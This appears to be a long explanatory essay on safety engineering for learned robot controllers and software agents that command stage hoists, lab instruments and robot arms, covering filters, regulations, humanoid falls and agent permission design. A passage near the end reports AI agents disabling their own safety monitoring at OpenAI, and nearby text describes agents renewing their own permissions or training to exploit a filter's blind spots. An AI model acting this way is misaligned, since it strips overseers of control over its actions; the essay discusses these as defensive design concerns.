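Römer and colleagues tested a real robot arm on three tasks. It sorted blocks while a person took some away, took blocks from a person's moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Most of the tests used smaller policies trained for one task, but a vision-language-action model also did the handover. Without the filter, the arm was in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every attempt included a violation. With the filter there were no violations, and average task success was 80%, compared with 79% without it.

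An "unsafe state" here means that a harmful collision was possible if the person moved in the worst way, so the 56% is not the rate of actual collisions. By the rule of three used earlier for stage movements, 120 attempts without a violation rule out only violation rates above about one in 40. The evidence that violations are rarer than that is the proof, which holds only if its assumptions are true.

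Wilkinson and colleagues ran 1,600 simulated attempts with π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, in scenes full of obstacles. The filter, which protected the whole arm and whatever the gripper was holding, raised the share of collision-free attempts from 23.1% to 91.2%. When the researchers left out the held object, the share fell to 76.7%, so a filter has to account for how a held object changes the robot's shape.

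In principle, a filter that covers the whole robot should prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why some still occurred: the sensors never detected certain obstacles, objects slipped in the gripper, and contact in the simulator interfered with how well the motors followed commands. They also ran the filter on a real arm, which moved a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. This shows that the method can run fast enough on real hardware, but two successful runs are too few to estimate its failure rate well.

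*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot controlled by either π0.5 or Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. The robot had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle directly in its path in every attempt. It hit the obstacle every time without a safety filter. Adding the filter prevented all collisions, but the robot completed far fewer tasks.

| Experiment | Measure of danger | Without filter | With filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
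|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, real robot | Time in an unsafe state | 56% | 0% | 79% | 80% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | Attempts with a collision | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, π0.5 | Attempts with a collision | 100% | 0% | 37.5% | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, GR00T N1.5 | Attempts with a collision | 100% | 0% | 52.5% | 40% |

Success rates without a filter include attempts in which the robot hit something but still finished. In all three experiments, the filter raised the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision. In Wilkinson and colleagues' simulation, that share rose from 18.3% to 52.1%.

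### When the safeguards act all the time

A rehearsed cue should hardly ever trigger a safeguard, but in Huang and colleagues' tests the filter had to act in every attempt. The researchers placed the obstacles deliberately, though a robot on a crowded stage or in a crowded workshop could easily meet one on every task.

The low success rates show that such frequent corrections can make the policy fail at its task. The policy learned from examples in which a person guided the arm along the direct path. When the filter pushes the arm to one side, the cameras show a view that was missing from the training data. The policy's next command is likely to be worse, and the filter may have to correct that one too, which keeps the robot safe but moves it further from the situations it was trained on.

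Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the training data. They kept the number of demonstrations the same, but had people complete the task along curved paths and paths to the left and right, or steer around obstacles in several ways. With the filter on, success rose to between 65% and 90%. They also proved that mixing in new demonstrations brings the training data closer to the situations the filtered robot encounters, provided the new demonstrations resemble those situations more closely than the original ones do. The experiment is more persuasive than the proof, because nobody can confirm that condition while collecting the data, before the filtered robot has run.

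The filter was still necessary after the varied training. When the researchers switched the filter off, π0.5 avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of attempts with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

Another solution is to slow the robot while keeping it on its path. In the block-sorting task, Römer and colleagues' filter achieved 80% success, compared with 43% for one based on a control barrier function. A paused robot is still in a familiar position and can continue when the person moves away. This works less well with fixed obstacles such as scenery, because the robot stays stopped as long as they block its path. The better choice depends on whether the likely obstacles are people or objects.

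Engineers can also train the policy with the filter in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that a policy trained this way learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. But training could also reward movements that exploit errors in the filter, such as an approach from its blind side. This risk is a good reason to keep the final safety controller out of training and give it different sensors.

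Frequent demands also change the reliability calculation. A robot that repeated a task like Huang and colleagues' every 30 seconds for eight hours would hit something 960 times a day without the filter. If the filter missed one in a thousand of these collisions, the safety controller would have to prevent about one a day.

At that rate, as with the limit switch that had to act every day, a hidden fault would cause an accident long before a yearly inspection could find it. Designers who expect daily demands should therefore not reuse the SIL of a stage device that rarely has to act. An automatic self-test helps only if it runs much more often than the demands occur.

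Frequent interruptions also tempt people to bypass a safeguard, as the factory surveys found. In the drawer task, GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 70% of attempts without the filter and 40% with it, so a manager who overlooked the collisions might switch the filter off. Better training data improves performance and reduces this temptation.

Frequent corrections are useful because they produce data that theatres lack. A filter can log every correction, so engineers can quickly establish a baseline for a robot that needs 960 a day. If the number rises after an update to the learned controller, they can investigate before the safety controller has to handle the increase.

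### European rules for learned safety functions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Two of its strictest categories cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers must have these products assessed by an independent body instead of approving them themselves.

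The robot's legal treatment therefore depends partly on what its learned model does. If the model detects people and decides when the arm must stop, it performs a safety function and probably belongs in the strict category. If the model only proposes movements, and a conventional scanner and safety controller protect people, the model probably falls outside that category. The manufacturer still has to assess the whole machine, including hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour evolves.

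The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, which would exclude most robots with a fixed model. The testing company Intertek (2025) prefers a broader reading, in which evolution during training counts even if the model never changes again. Most learned safety components would then need the independent assessment. The broader reading fits the risk better, since a fixed model can be just as hard to predict as one that keeps learning.

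The regulation is clearer about updates. A digital change that the manufacturer did not plan counts as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine needs certain additional protective measures as a result. An update that makes an arm move faster than its guards can handle could meet this test. The same update is less likely to meet it if an independent safeguard already limits the arm's speed.

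The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI on matters such as data and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, takes machinery out of the direct scope of those requirements. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

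Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the change leaves safeguards uncertain and could weaken them. Their point about uncertainty is fair, because nobody has seen the final text. But the change itself does not create a two-year gap, because the same regulation also postpones the AI Act's requirements for other high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. Machinery will fall behind only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules.

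In the meantime, manufacturers must meet the general health and safety requirements in full, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European workplace safety. Manufacturers can also use standards written for the AI Act until specific ones for machinery exist.

These rules may not cover a stage robot that moves performers. The Machinery Regulation still excludes machines that move performers during artistic performances, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, does not apply to robots that lift or transport people. The regulation therefore covers an arm that plants trees beside a dancer but not one that lifts the dancer. The designer of a lifting arm would have to rely mainly on the stage standard, whose worked examples involve hoists, winches and lifts.

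## Hazards that a stop or a limit does not remove

Brakes, travel limits and force limits rest on the assumption that a machine is safe when it stands still or moves gently. This is nearly always true of a batten, but some robots fall over when they lose power, and a robot arm that moves slowly and gently can still hand a patient the wrong medicine. Robots also work in places that nobody has checked in advance, and their safeguards may stop them so often that people want to switch the safeguards off. Each of these problems limits how much stage practice can apply to robots, though theatres have already dealt with some of them.

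### A curtain that has to fall

In a fire, the safe position for a safety curtain is fully lowered. CEN's draft excludes safety curtains. ESTA covers their hoists and takes several of its rules from NFPA 80, the American standard for fire doors.

Gravity drives the curtain's emergency descent, which has its own release. Once triggered, the curtain closes completely at a set speed, regardless of any faults in the hoist. The hoist's controls then do not work until someone resets the release. The falling curtain can turn the hoist's motor at up to twice its normal speed, while a hydraulic governor limits the descent. ESTA warns that an operator who tried to stop the curtain by pressing "up" could create a hazard, and recommends a sensor that disables the motor once emergency closing begins.

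The curtain must also be able to close without the building's normal power. Any electricity it needs has to come from a monitored battery or the emergency supply.

This exception follows the same principle as the spring-closed brake, because gravity closes the curtain without a computer. The designer has chosen a different safe state. A robot designer can do the same if the robot has a safe state it can reach without power.

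### Bringing down a stranded performer

A brake that stops a flown performer leaves them hanging in a harness. This is safe at first but becomes more dangerous over time, because a person who hangs upright without moving can develop suspension trauma. ANSI describes the purpose of its performer flying standard, E1.43, as safety "under all circumstances associated with performer flying", which has to include the time after a stop.

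According to Actors' Equity's *More Info for Performing Flying Systems*, E1.43 covers suspension trauma and describes the roles of the flying team, including rescue riggers and a first aid attendant. The union recommends that crews inspect the rescue equipment before every rehearsal or performance with flying, and never keep it behind a locked door. Actsafe's *Performer Flying and Aerial Stunts Information Sheet 14* (2022), a Canadian guide, recommends a fall arrest system with a plan for retrieving anyone it catches.

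Two plans from the Royal Conservatoire of Scotland, a drama school, show what a rescue involves. Under the *Hypochondriac Rescue Plan for Person Flying on Automation*, the show continues after a failure unless the performer signals discomfort. If the performer signals, the crew clears the stage, closes the curtain, turns on the working lights and fetches an access tower. This plan's weakness is that a performer who is about to faint may not manage to signal. The *Automation Rescue Plan* stops the show immediately. A rescuer goes up to the grid above the stage, takes over control of the hoist there and lowers the performer. If that is not possible, the crew brings ladders.

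Under the first plan, the crew also presses the emergency stop to keep the system from suddenly restarting. Locking off the power would be more reliable, but it would also disable the hoist that might otherwise lower the performer.

A robot that lifts patients out of bed would have the same problem if it stopped halfway. Staff would need a way to lower the patient that did not depend on whatever had failed, and they would need to have practised using it.

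### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot has no brake that makes it safe in every position. Its motors constantly adjust its balance, so if a safety controller cuts their torque mid-step, the robot falls. The engineering association IEEE (2025) notes that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable when it stands still.

If a stop makes a robot fall, the fall can be far more dangerous than the movement the stop was meant to prevent. A 70 kg robot that collapses, dropping its centre of mass by 0.7 metres, releases about 480 joules in a little under 0.4 seconds. Römer and colleagues used a limit of 0.265 joules for a blow to a free hand.

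A fall also extends the danger area. In the earlier example of a robot and a person walking towards each other, the safety controller had to trigger a stop at a distance of 0.99 metres. But a robot 1.75 metres tall that falls without bending can hit someone 1.75 metres away, so cutting its power at 0.99 metres could make it fall on the person.

Locking every joint with spring-closed brakes would help only if the robot was already balanced. A heavy load may make the robot unstable in a posture that is stable with empty hands. If the same robot holds a 23 kg box 40 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 10 centimetres, which could bring it close to the toes.

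The American company Agility Robotics found this out with Digit, its humanoid warehouse robot. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how the third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. They later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can come to rest without falling. The company still kept these robots behind barriers.

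Agility's newest model, Digit 5, has no such barriers. When people are near, it stops or sits down if necessary, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

A robot has little time to react when a person comes around a corner. If the person appears 3 metres away and walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they come within 1.75 metres after about 0.8 seconds. If the robot took 2 seconds to sit down, it would have to detect the person about 5 metres away, which may be impossible at a corner.

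Cutting power can topple a standing robot, so having it sit down first is a good way to stop it safely. However, sitting down requires working motors, enough battery charge and software that keeps the robot balanced, none of which a hoist's brake needs. If a learned controller normally keeps the robot upright, engineers should give the safety controller a separate, simpler program for sitting down, so that the emergency stop doesn't depend on the software whose mistakes it is supposed to contain.

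A designer can avoid much of the problem by using a wide wheeled base, which stays upright without power. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar wheeled machines and pose a bigger risk near people. A designer therefore needs a strong reason to choose legs for a machine that works on a flat floor.

### Standards for balancing robots

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will be the first international standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, with several rounds of comment and voting still ahead. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the project started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline,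 which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that it began in January 2026.

Even when finished, the standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover robots in homes, and a second part will cover complete installations. The standard might apply to a robot on a theatre stage, since the audience stays off the stage, but probably not to one that walks down the aisle.

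China is planning a broader set of standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a draft plan to write these standards by 2028. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry also announced proposed projects for nine mandatory standards, open for comment until 9 December. One is on ethical design, and the other eight include mechanical and electrical safety.

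Research has not filled the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered standards or cybersecurity. Buyers of balancing robots will therefore have to rely largely on manufacturers' own safety cases for another year or two.

### Gentle movements that cause harm

A robot arm carrying a cup of tea to a child can scald the child by tipping the cup, even if the arm moves at 3 centimetres per second, stays within its permitted area and touches nobody. The arm's kinetic energy at that speed is about a thousandth of a joule, but 250 millilitres of tea at 80°C holds about 45,000 joules more heat than it would at body temperature. Limiting the arm's force or speed does not reduce that heat.

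Giving the wrong medicine is even harder to prevent with a stop or a limit, because the movement can be identical to the one that gives the right medicine. Stage safeguards have the same weakness, as the *Spider-Man* landings showed.

Interlocks can cover some of these hazards. A gripper could stay closed on a box of tablets until a scanner had matched the barcode to the patient's prescription, and a temperature sensor could stop the arm from handing over a very hot drink. These are ordinary safety functions, and engineers can test them without knowing anything about the model that moves the arm. Hospitals and care homes should use them wherever the dangerous tasks are few and known in advance.

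The method works less well for a general household robot. If it handles 200 kinds of object, it could bring together 19,900 pairs, and some pairs, such as a towel and a lit hob, create a danger that neither object poses alone. Nobody will fit a sensor for each such pair, so the robot's model has to recognise many of these dangers itself, and its judgement needs testing.

Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark for this purpose. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated undesirable situations from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes, and compared models' judgements with people's. Agreement was highest, at 84.3%, when the model followed rules written by another model, rather than human-written rules or no rules. A successor, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal and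 colleagues, 2025), adds generated videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe. It also tests whether models stay within a particular robot's limits, such as its maximum load.

A score of 84.3% means a disagreement in roughly one case out of six. This is not an accident rate, because newer models may well do better and the cases are much harder than an average household task. Still, such scores fall far short of the reliability required of a safety function. A model that faced ten dangerous choices a day and was right 99.9% of the time would make a mistake about every 100 days. That is more than 400 mistakes per million hours, while SIL 2 permits at most one dangerous failure in the same time. Confirming the 99.9% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 test cases without an error.

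Judging a scene is also easier than acting on the judgement. A model may answer correctly when asked whether a child should have hot tea, yet fail to make that judgement while carrying the cup.

Some harms are not physical. Zhou and Zhang report that the planned Chinese ethics standard would prohibit humanoids from encouraging emotional dependence and would require the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. Requiring confirmation is a kind of interlock, but emotional dependence can build up over months of conversation, so there is no single movement to block.

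### Places that nobody has rehearsed

Stage crews know where the walls, pits and scenery are, and they rehearse until the performers know too. A mobile robot may meet a new obstacle on every trip. Its interlocks then depend on cameras and other sensors that interpret the scene, whereas a door switch on a stage lift only has to open a contact. Xinhua reports that reflections and dust can disrupt a humanoid's perception even in factories.

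*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit on what makes homes more difficult for robots: children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass argues that robots must learn from every failure in a continuous loop, and that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless car companies in building one. iMerit has a commercial interest in this argument, but Koetsier is right that a polished demonstration takes place in good conditions and so provides no evidence about rare and confusing ones.

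Driverless cars can still go wrong after a decade of such work. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. The company says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

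No limit on speed, braking or distance would have kept the cars out, because the road surface had not changed and a car could drive on it slowly and smoothly without coming near anyone. The closure was a temporary rule about a place. Its nearest equivalent on stage is the software interlock a crew writes for one show.

A car could follow such a rule in the same way if somebody marked the closure on its map before it arrived. Road crews could also put transmitters on their cones to send the boundary directly to the car. Both methods replace perception with an interlock, but the interlock fails if a crew closes a lane in a hurry and forgets to switch on the transmitter, so the car still has to understand cones, signs and police officers. Stopping is only a partial fallback, because a stationary car in an open freeway lane may be hit from behind.

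The best reply to the objection also comes from Waymo, whose cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers in its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. A machine that does not follow a rehearsed path can therefore be safer than people, at least as measured by injury crashes, which exclude cases where a car drives into a closure and hits nothing.

Humanoid robots have no comparable record. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 270 million miles would take about 13.5 million hours. Claims Journal puts Agility's total at more than 65,000 hours, about one two-hundredth of that, and its earlier robots spent those hours behind barriers. Even if no safeguard had failed dangerously in that time, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one failure in 22,000 hours.

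Agility's solution is to make its robots' surroundings more like a stage. The company began in factories and warehouses because it could check its assumptions about the people and spaces there, and it expects to need far more evidence before its robots enter shops or homes. This order is sensible because marked routes, trained staff and fixed shelves replace some of what rehearsal provides in a theatre.

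### Stops that nobody needed

A robot that stops for every passing worker protects people but gets less done. In a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal republished, Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. If someone walked past each robot every five minutes, and the robot sat down each time, the warehouse would have 1,800 interruptions an hour. If each interruption lasted 20 seconds, the robots would lose about 7% of their working time. The factory surveys on bypassed safeguards suggest that some managers would then bypass the stop.

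False alarms add to the problem. Suppose a detector checks for people ten times a second and wrongly reports a person in one check in a million. Even with such an excellent detector, 150 robots would make more than five needless stops an hour between them. The designer could require two detections in a row before a robot stops, which would add a tenth of a second to the reaction time. If a person moving at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second were approaching each other, they would need another 26 centimetres between them. Requiring a second detection would eliminate most random errors, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a reflection on a polished floor.

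A staged response makes caution less disruptive. The robot can slow down when somebody is far away, stop when they come closer and sit only if they keep approaching. Digit 5 also gives visible and audible signals before it moves, which may help people keep out of its way.

Designers should also plan for someone switching the detector off anyway. The safety controller could then limit the robot to a very low speed until the detector is working again. A manager who disabled the detector to save time would lose more time than before, but a technician could still move the robot for a repair.

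### Whether the model has to understand danger

Engineers disagree about where to put most of their effort, and some think the model itself must understand danger. Koetsier summarises Cass's argument that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something went wrong earlier in its decisions. A model that understands why hot tea is dangerous can keep a cup of it away from a child, and it may recognise hazards that nobody has written a rule for.

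The opposing view is that people can rely only on hardware that works independently of the model. A model that misreads a camera image may select a dangerous movement and, because of the same error, classify it as safe. Tests cannot cover every scene, and an update may change the model's behaviour. A brake or a safety-rated speed limit has a known failure rate and works the same way after every model update.

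Both arguments are correct about different hazards.

| Situation | Independent safeguards | The model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The main program freezes | Stop the machine | No help |
| A person stands in the arm's path | Stop the arm if a separate sensor detects them | Can plan another route |
| A humanoid starts to lose its balance | Can start a controlled sit, which needs working motors | Can avoid risky postures and loads |
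| A child is about to receive a hot drink | Help only if someone has fitted a suitable sensor | Can wait or choose another cup |
| A road is closed for one night | Help only if someone has marked the boundary electronically | Can recognise cones and police |

Designers should not rely on the model to protect against hazards that independent safeguards can cover, because its error rate is too high and too hard to measure. The model's judgement may be the only protection against the other hazards, which is a reason to restrict what the robot may handle and where it may go until there is better evidence.

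The line between safeguards and trained models is already becoming less clear. Agility's Digit 5 has a safeguard that detects people using a trained AI model, which runs on board on an Nvidia computing platform. Agility wants manufacturers to measure how often such models fail, build in ways to detect the failures, and monitor the models after delivery in case their performance drifts. It is contributing to a technical specification on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The company also plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, when the new Machinery Regulation takes effect, so an independent body may have to assess the detector.

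When the model's commands conflict with the safeguards, the simplest rule is that the model may make the robot more cautious but never less. It may refuse a task or slow the robot down, but it may not cancel a stop. This rule has exceptions that a designer must work out beforehand. If a robot is tilting a pan of hot oil when somebody walks in, freezing in place could keep the oil pouring. The safety controller would need to level the pan before stopping the robot, just as a humanoid needs to sit down before it stops.

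## Software agents that command machines

When a tool-using agent calls a function that sends a batten to 8 metres, other programs carry out the movement. The same agent can command a hoist, a laboratory robot, a drone or a building's ventilation without controlling their motors directly, but it usually gets only occasional readings of what each machine is doing.

### From an instruction to a movement

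Suppose a stage manager types "clear the stage for the second act". The agent calls a function that returns the height of every batten, and the model works out that batten 12 has to rise from 2 metres to 8. The model then writes a function call containing the batten's number, the target height and a speed. A gateway, an ordinary program between the agent and the machinery, checks the call and sends it over the network to the device controller, which runs the movement like any other cue.

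The model is usually the slowest step. If it takes 4 seconds to process a new reading and respond, a batten moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 1 metre in that time, and one moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 4.8 metres. An agent with this delay can choose targets and start movements, but a faster system has to stop them.

The agent's information may also be out of date. If a technician lowers batten 12 after the agent has read its height, the command "go up 6 metres" leaves the batten in the wrong place, but "go to 8 metres" does not. If the network delivers the command twice, "go up 6 metres" raises the batten 12 metres, while "go to 8 metres" still stops it at 8 metres. The gateway can also require every call to include the height the agent last read, and refuse the call if the batten is no longer at that height.

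When more than one person or agent controls a machine, their commands can conflict even if everyone's information is correct. The technician may be lowering the batten from a panel when the agent's command to raise it arrives, or another agent may need the same batten for the lights.

### Language models with real equipment

Recent experiments show how much agents can already do with physical equipment, and how much their safeguards differ. For *Project Fetch* (2025), the AI company Anthropic split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Each team had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, but only one could use Anthropic's model Claude. Ilie, Freeman and Troy, in *Project Fetch* (2026), gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, without a human team. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, the model took less than 10 minutes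 on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the other team.

The model still failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but with too little control. People steering by hand had learned to fetch it with practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct the next push.

The main safeguard was a researcher who approved the model's commands. Approval filters out commands that look dangerous, but it cannot stop a robot that goes the wrong way after an approved program starts. During the 2025 experiment, a runaway robot dog almost hit one of the teams.

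Two laboratory systems put more checks between the model and the machine. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) in Toronto let an agent choose measurements on an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. The agent had to find which of six oxidant systems, at four strengths, produced the most of a dye compound. People prepared the 28 samples and approved the method, injection volume, permitted samples and number of injections. The agent correctly identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant, and at one point worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher.

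Each request had to pass checks by several programs. The agent's own software checked that a researcher had enabled the agent and that the request was within the approved limits. A database server checked that the sample existed. A service on the instrument's computer then checked that the method was on an approved list, that nobody else was using the instrument and that the queue had room. These checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 function calls. Half of those 12 were repeated calls or requests for samples already in the queue, simple mistakes that an ordinary program can catch.

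The system in Toronto had weaknesses too. A researcher decided to measure every sample and raise the limit from 20 injections to 30, but the interface had no way to amend an approved plan. Somebody therefore wrote the new number directly into the record, outside the approval process. Liu and colleagues never tried the system's emergency stop during the experiment. That stop blocks new requests, whereas a stage emergency stop has to halt machines that are already moving.

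In *LabApprentice* (2026), Xu, Jia and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame had Claude Opus 5.5 write and run the code for a robot arm. The arm poured liquids and set a hot plate by turning its knob, and Claude reused its earlier programs in later tasks. In the last and longest task, the system made two samples of a conductive gel with conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, compared with 0.71 for a gel that the researchers made by hand.

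All the arm's movements went through a separate program with fixed rules. It refused any movement faster than 30 degrees per second, any that overlapped with another, and any whose starting position was more than 2 degrees from the arm's measured position. The last rule guarded against commands based on out-of-date information. The program always let stop commands through.

However, the operator enabled movement once, when the program started, and did not have to hold a control. The agent also supplied the list of obstacles, so the program could let the arm hit the balance if the agent left it off the list. In one run without the stored programs, the agent cracked a mould and the operator ended the run. The rules covered speed and position but not force, so they did little to protect fragile objects.

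### Limits in the device, not in the prompt

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its instructions, for example "never move a batten faster than 0.25 metres per second". The model will probably follow the rule most of the time, but it may lose track of it during a long task, misjudge whether it applies, or confuse metres with feet. A speed limit set in the drive works whatever the model outputs.

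Several studies of laboratories support this preference. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", in which a model can write a fluent command without understanding its physical consequences. *LABSHIELD* (2026) found that models still had significant trouble interpreting complex laboratory risks. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which experts judged only 24.9% of 607 agent-generated protocols executable. Newer models may do better, but a designer can't rely on that when setting a limit.

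Turning written rules into automatic checks helps but is not enough by itself. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turned laboratory rules into checks that run while an agent works, and unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%. Checks derived from ordinary language can miss a rule or misread it. A numerical limit that an engineer sets and tests in the device leaves less room for such errors, but it covers only hazards that can be expressed as a number.

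The separation rule for show computers also applies to agents. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). That is a good reason to keep safety settings where an agent cannot reach them.

### A permission that a person has to renew

On stage, a programmed movement continues only while an operator holds a control. The software equivalent is a permission that expires quickly unless a person renews it. While the operator holds down a button, the button's electronics send the safety controller a renewal every tenth of a second. When the operator lets go, the electronics stop sending renewals and send a stop command. If the command gets lost, the permission still expires.

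The designer has to decide how many missing renewals to tolerate. Suppose the wireless link loses one message in a hundred at random. If the machine stopped after two missing renewals in a row, it would stop needlessly about every 17 minutes. If it stopped after five, random losses would stop it needlessly only about once in 30 years of continuous use, though a half-second interruption would still stop it. However, the machine could then run for half a second after the link fails. ESTA's 340 kg example hoist would travel 46 centimetres in that time at full speed.

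The safety controller must measure the time with its own clock and number the renewals. Otherwise a congested network could deliver a batch of old renewals after the operator had let go, and the machine would keep moving. CEN's draft allows wireless controls only if they meet the same safety requirements as the rest of the installation. IEC's draft standard on wireless machine control (2025) covers the response to a lost connection and requires verification that commands affect only the intended device.

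The renewal must come from a person, because an automatic message from the agent would show only that its software is running. Many programs send such a message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. It helps detect a crash or a broken cable, but it often comes from a simple timer that can continue while the model waits for data or moves the wrong batten.

An agent that could renew its own permission would defeat the control as effectively as taping down the button. An on-screen button is therefore a poor choice if the agent can operate the same computer. A physical button connected to the safety controller is better, but the experiments on train drivers suggested that a person can hold a control without paying attention.

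A half-second permission would be impractical for the Toronto instrument, because nobody could hold a button for eight hours. The right duration depends on how much harm the machine can do before the permission expires. If an injection takes 15 minutes, a one-hour permission allows four injections, which might waste samples but are unlikely to hurt anyone.

### One commander at a time

CEN's rule that two stations may not control the same machine at once becomes exclusive control in software. A program has to claim a hoist before commanding it, and the hoist rejects commands from everyone else until the claim ends. In Toronto, the instrument's computer rejected two of the agent's requests because another session was using the instrument, and later rejected another because somebody was operating it directly through the manufacturer's software.

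A claim should also expire, or an agent that crashed could lock everyone else out. But a command delayed in the network could then reach a hoist after the agent's claim has expired and a technician has taken over. The device can reject such a command if it gives every claim a higher number than the last and refuses commands with an old number.

Exclusive control should apply to starting and steering a machine, but never to stopping it. A stagehand who sees someone in danger must be able to stop the hoist, no matter who has claimed control of it.

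### An agent that moves a batten

One design can combine these rules. An agent prepares the lighting for each scene and may move one motorised batten, which hangs from the 340 kg hoist. It can call only two functions. One returns the batten's height, load and status, and the other requests a move to a given height at a given speed.

The gateway checks each request against the permitted range of 1 to 16 metres above the stage. A separate safety controller limits the speed to 0.25 metres per second, monitors the load and cuts the power at the ends of travel. An operator with a clear view holds a wireless control. Under ESTA's draft, only competent people who have trained on a hoist system and know its manual should operate it. The person holding the control therefore remains the operator, and the agent only proposes movements.

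| Fault | What stops it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong height: 1 m instead of 10 m | The operator, because 1 m is within the permitted range | A wrong height that the operator does not notice |
| Excess speed: 0.9 m/s instead of 0.09 m/s | The gateway, or the safety controller if the gateway fails | A permitted speed that is too fast for the situation |
| Lost connection to the operator's control | The permission expires after half a second | A load that hangs in an awkward place |
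| Person below | The operator, or a floor scanner if the scene allows one | A person whom neither detects |
| Overloaded batten: 450 kg | The load sensor, which trips at 408 kg | A load that is wrong but below 408 kg |
| Altered settings in the gateway | The safety controller's own limits | A wrong limit that an authorised person enters there |

The low speed gives the operator time to act. At 0.25 metres per second, an operator who reacts in 1.27 seconds, the average for the drivers supervising automation, stops the batten within about 0.4 metres. If the stop message is lost and the batten stops only when the permission expires, it travels about 0.5 metres. At the hoist's full speed, the distance would be about 2 metres.

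The risks of moving the batten to the wrong height and of having people underneath it depend most on the operator. The crew can reduce both by narrowing the batten's range of travel. If no scene needs the batten below 4 metres, the gateway and the safety controller can both enforce that height as the lower limit. The agent could still choose the wrong height, and a loose lamp could still fall on someone, but the batten could not come down on anybody standing on the stage.

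A lost connection between the agent and the gateway is less dangerous, because the device controller already has the target and the operator can still stop the movement. When the connection returns, old requests must be treated as expired, and the agent must read the batten's height again before it sends a new one. CEN's draft prohibits automatic restarts after a protective device stops a machine because of an electrical fault, and the same rule makes sense here.

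The load sensor protects the hoist even if the agent's equipment list is wrong, as the load table was at the Mirror concert. But if the list gives the load as 150 kg and the batten carries 350 kg, the sensor does not trip. Load profile monitoring could detect the difference if the expected figure comes from someone who has weighed the lights, not from the agent's list.

The designer can store the safety controller's limits in memory that nobody can change over the network, so a technician has to open the cabinet with a key to change them. CEN's draft allows only trained, authorised people to reset limit switches. An agent could still influence the limits through the technician, for example by preparing a file with a mistake that the technician loads without checking. After any change, the technician should therefore test the limit by commanding a speed slightly above it on an empty stage.

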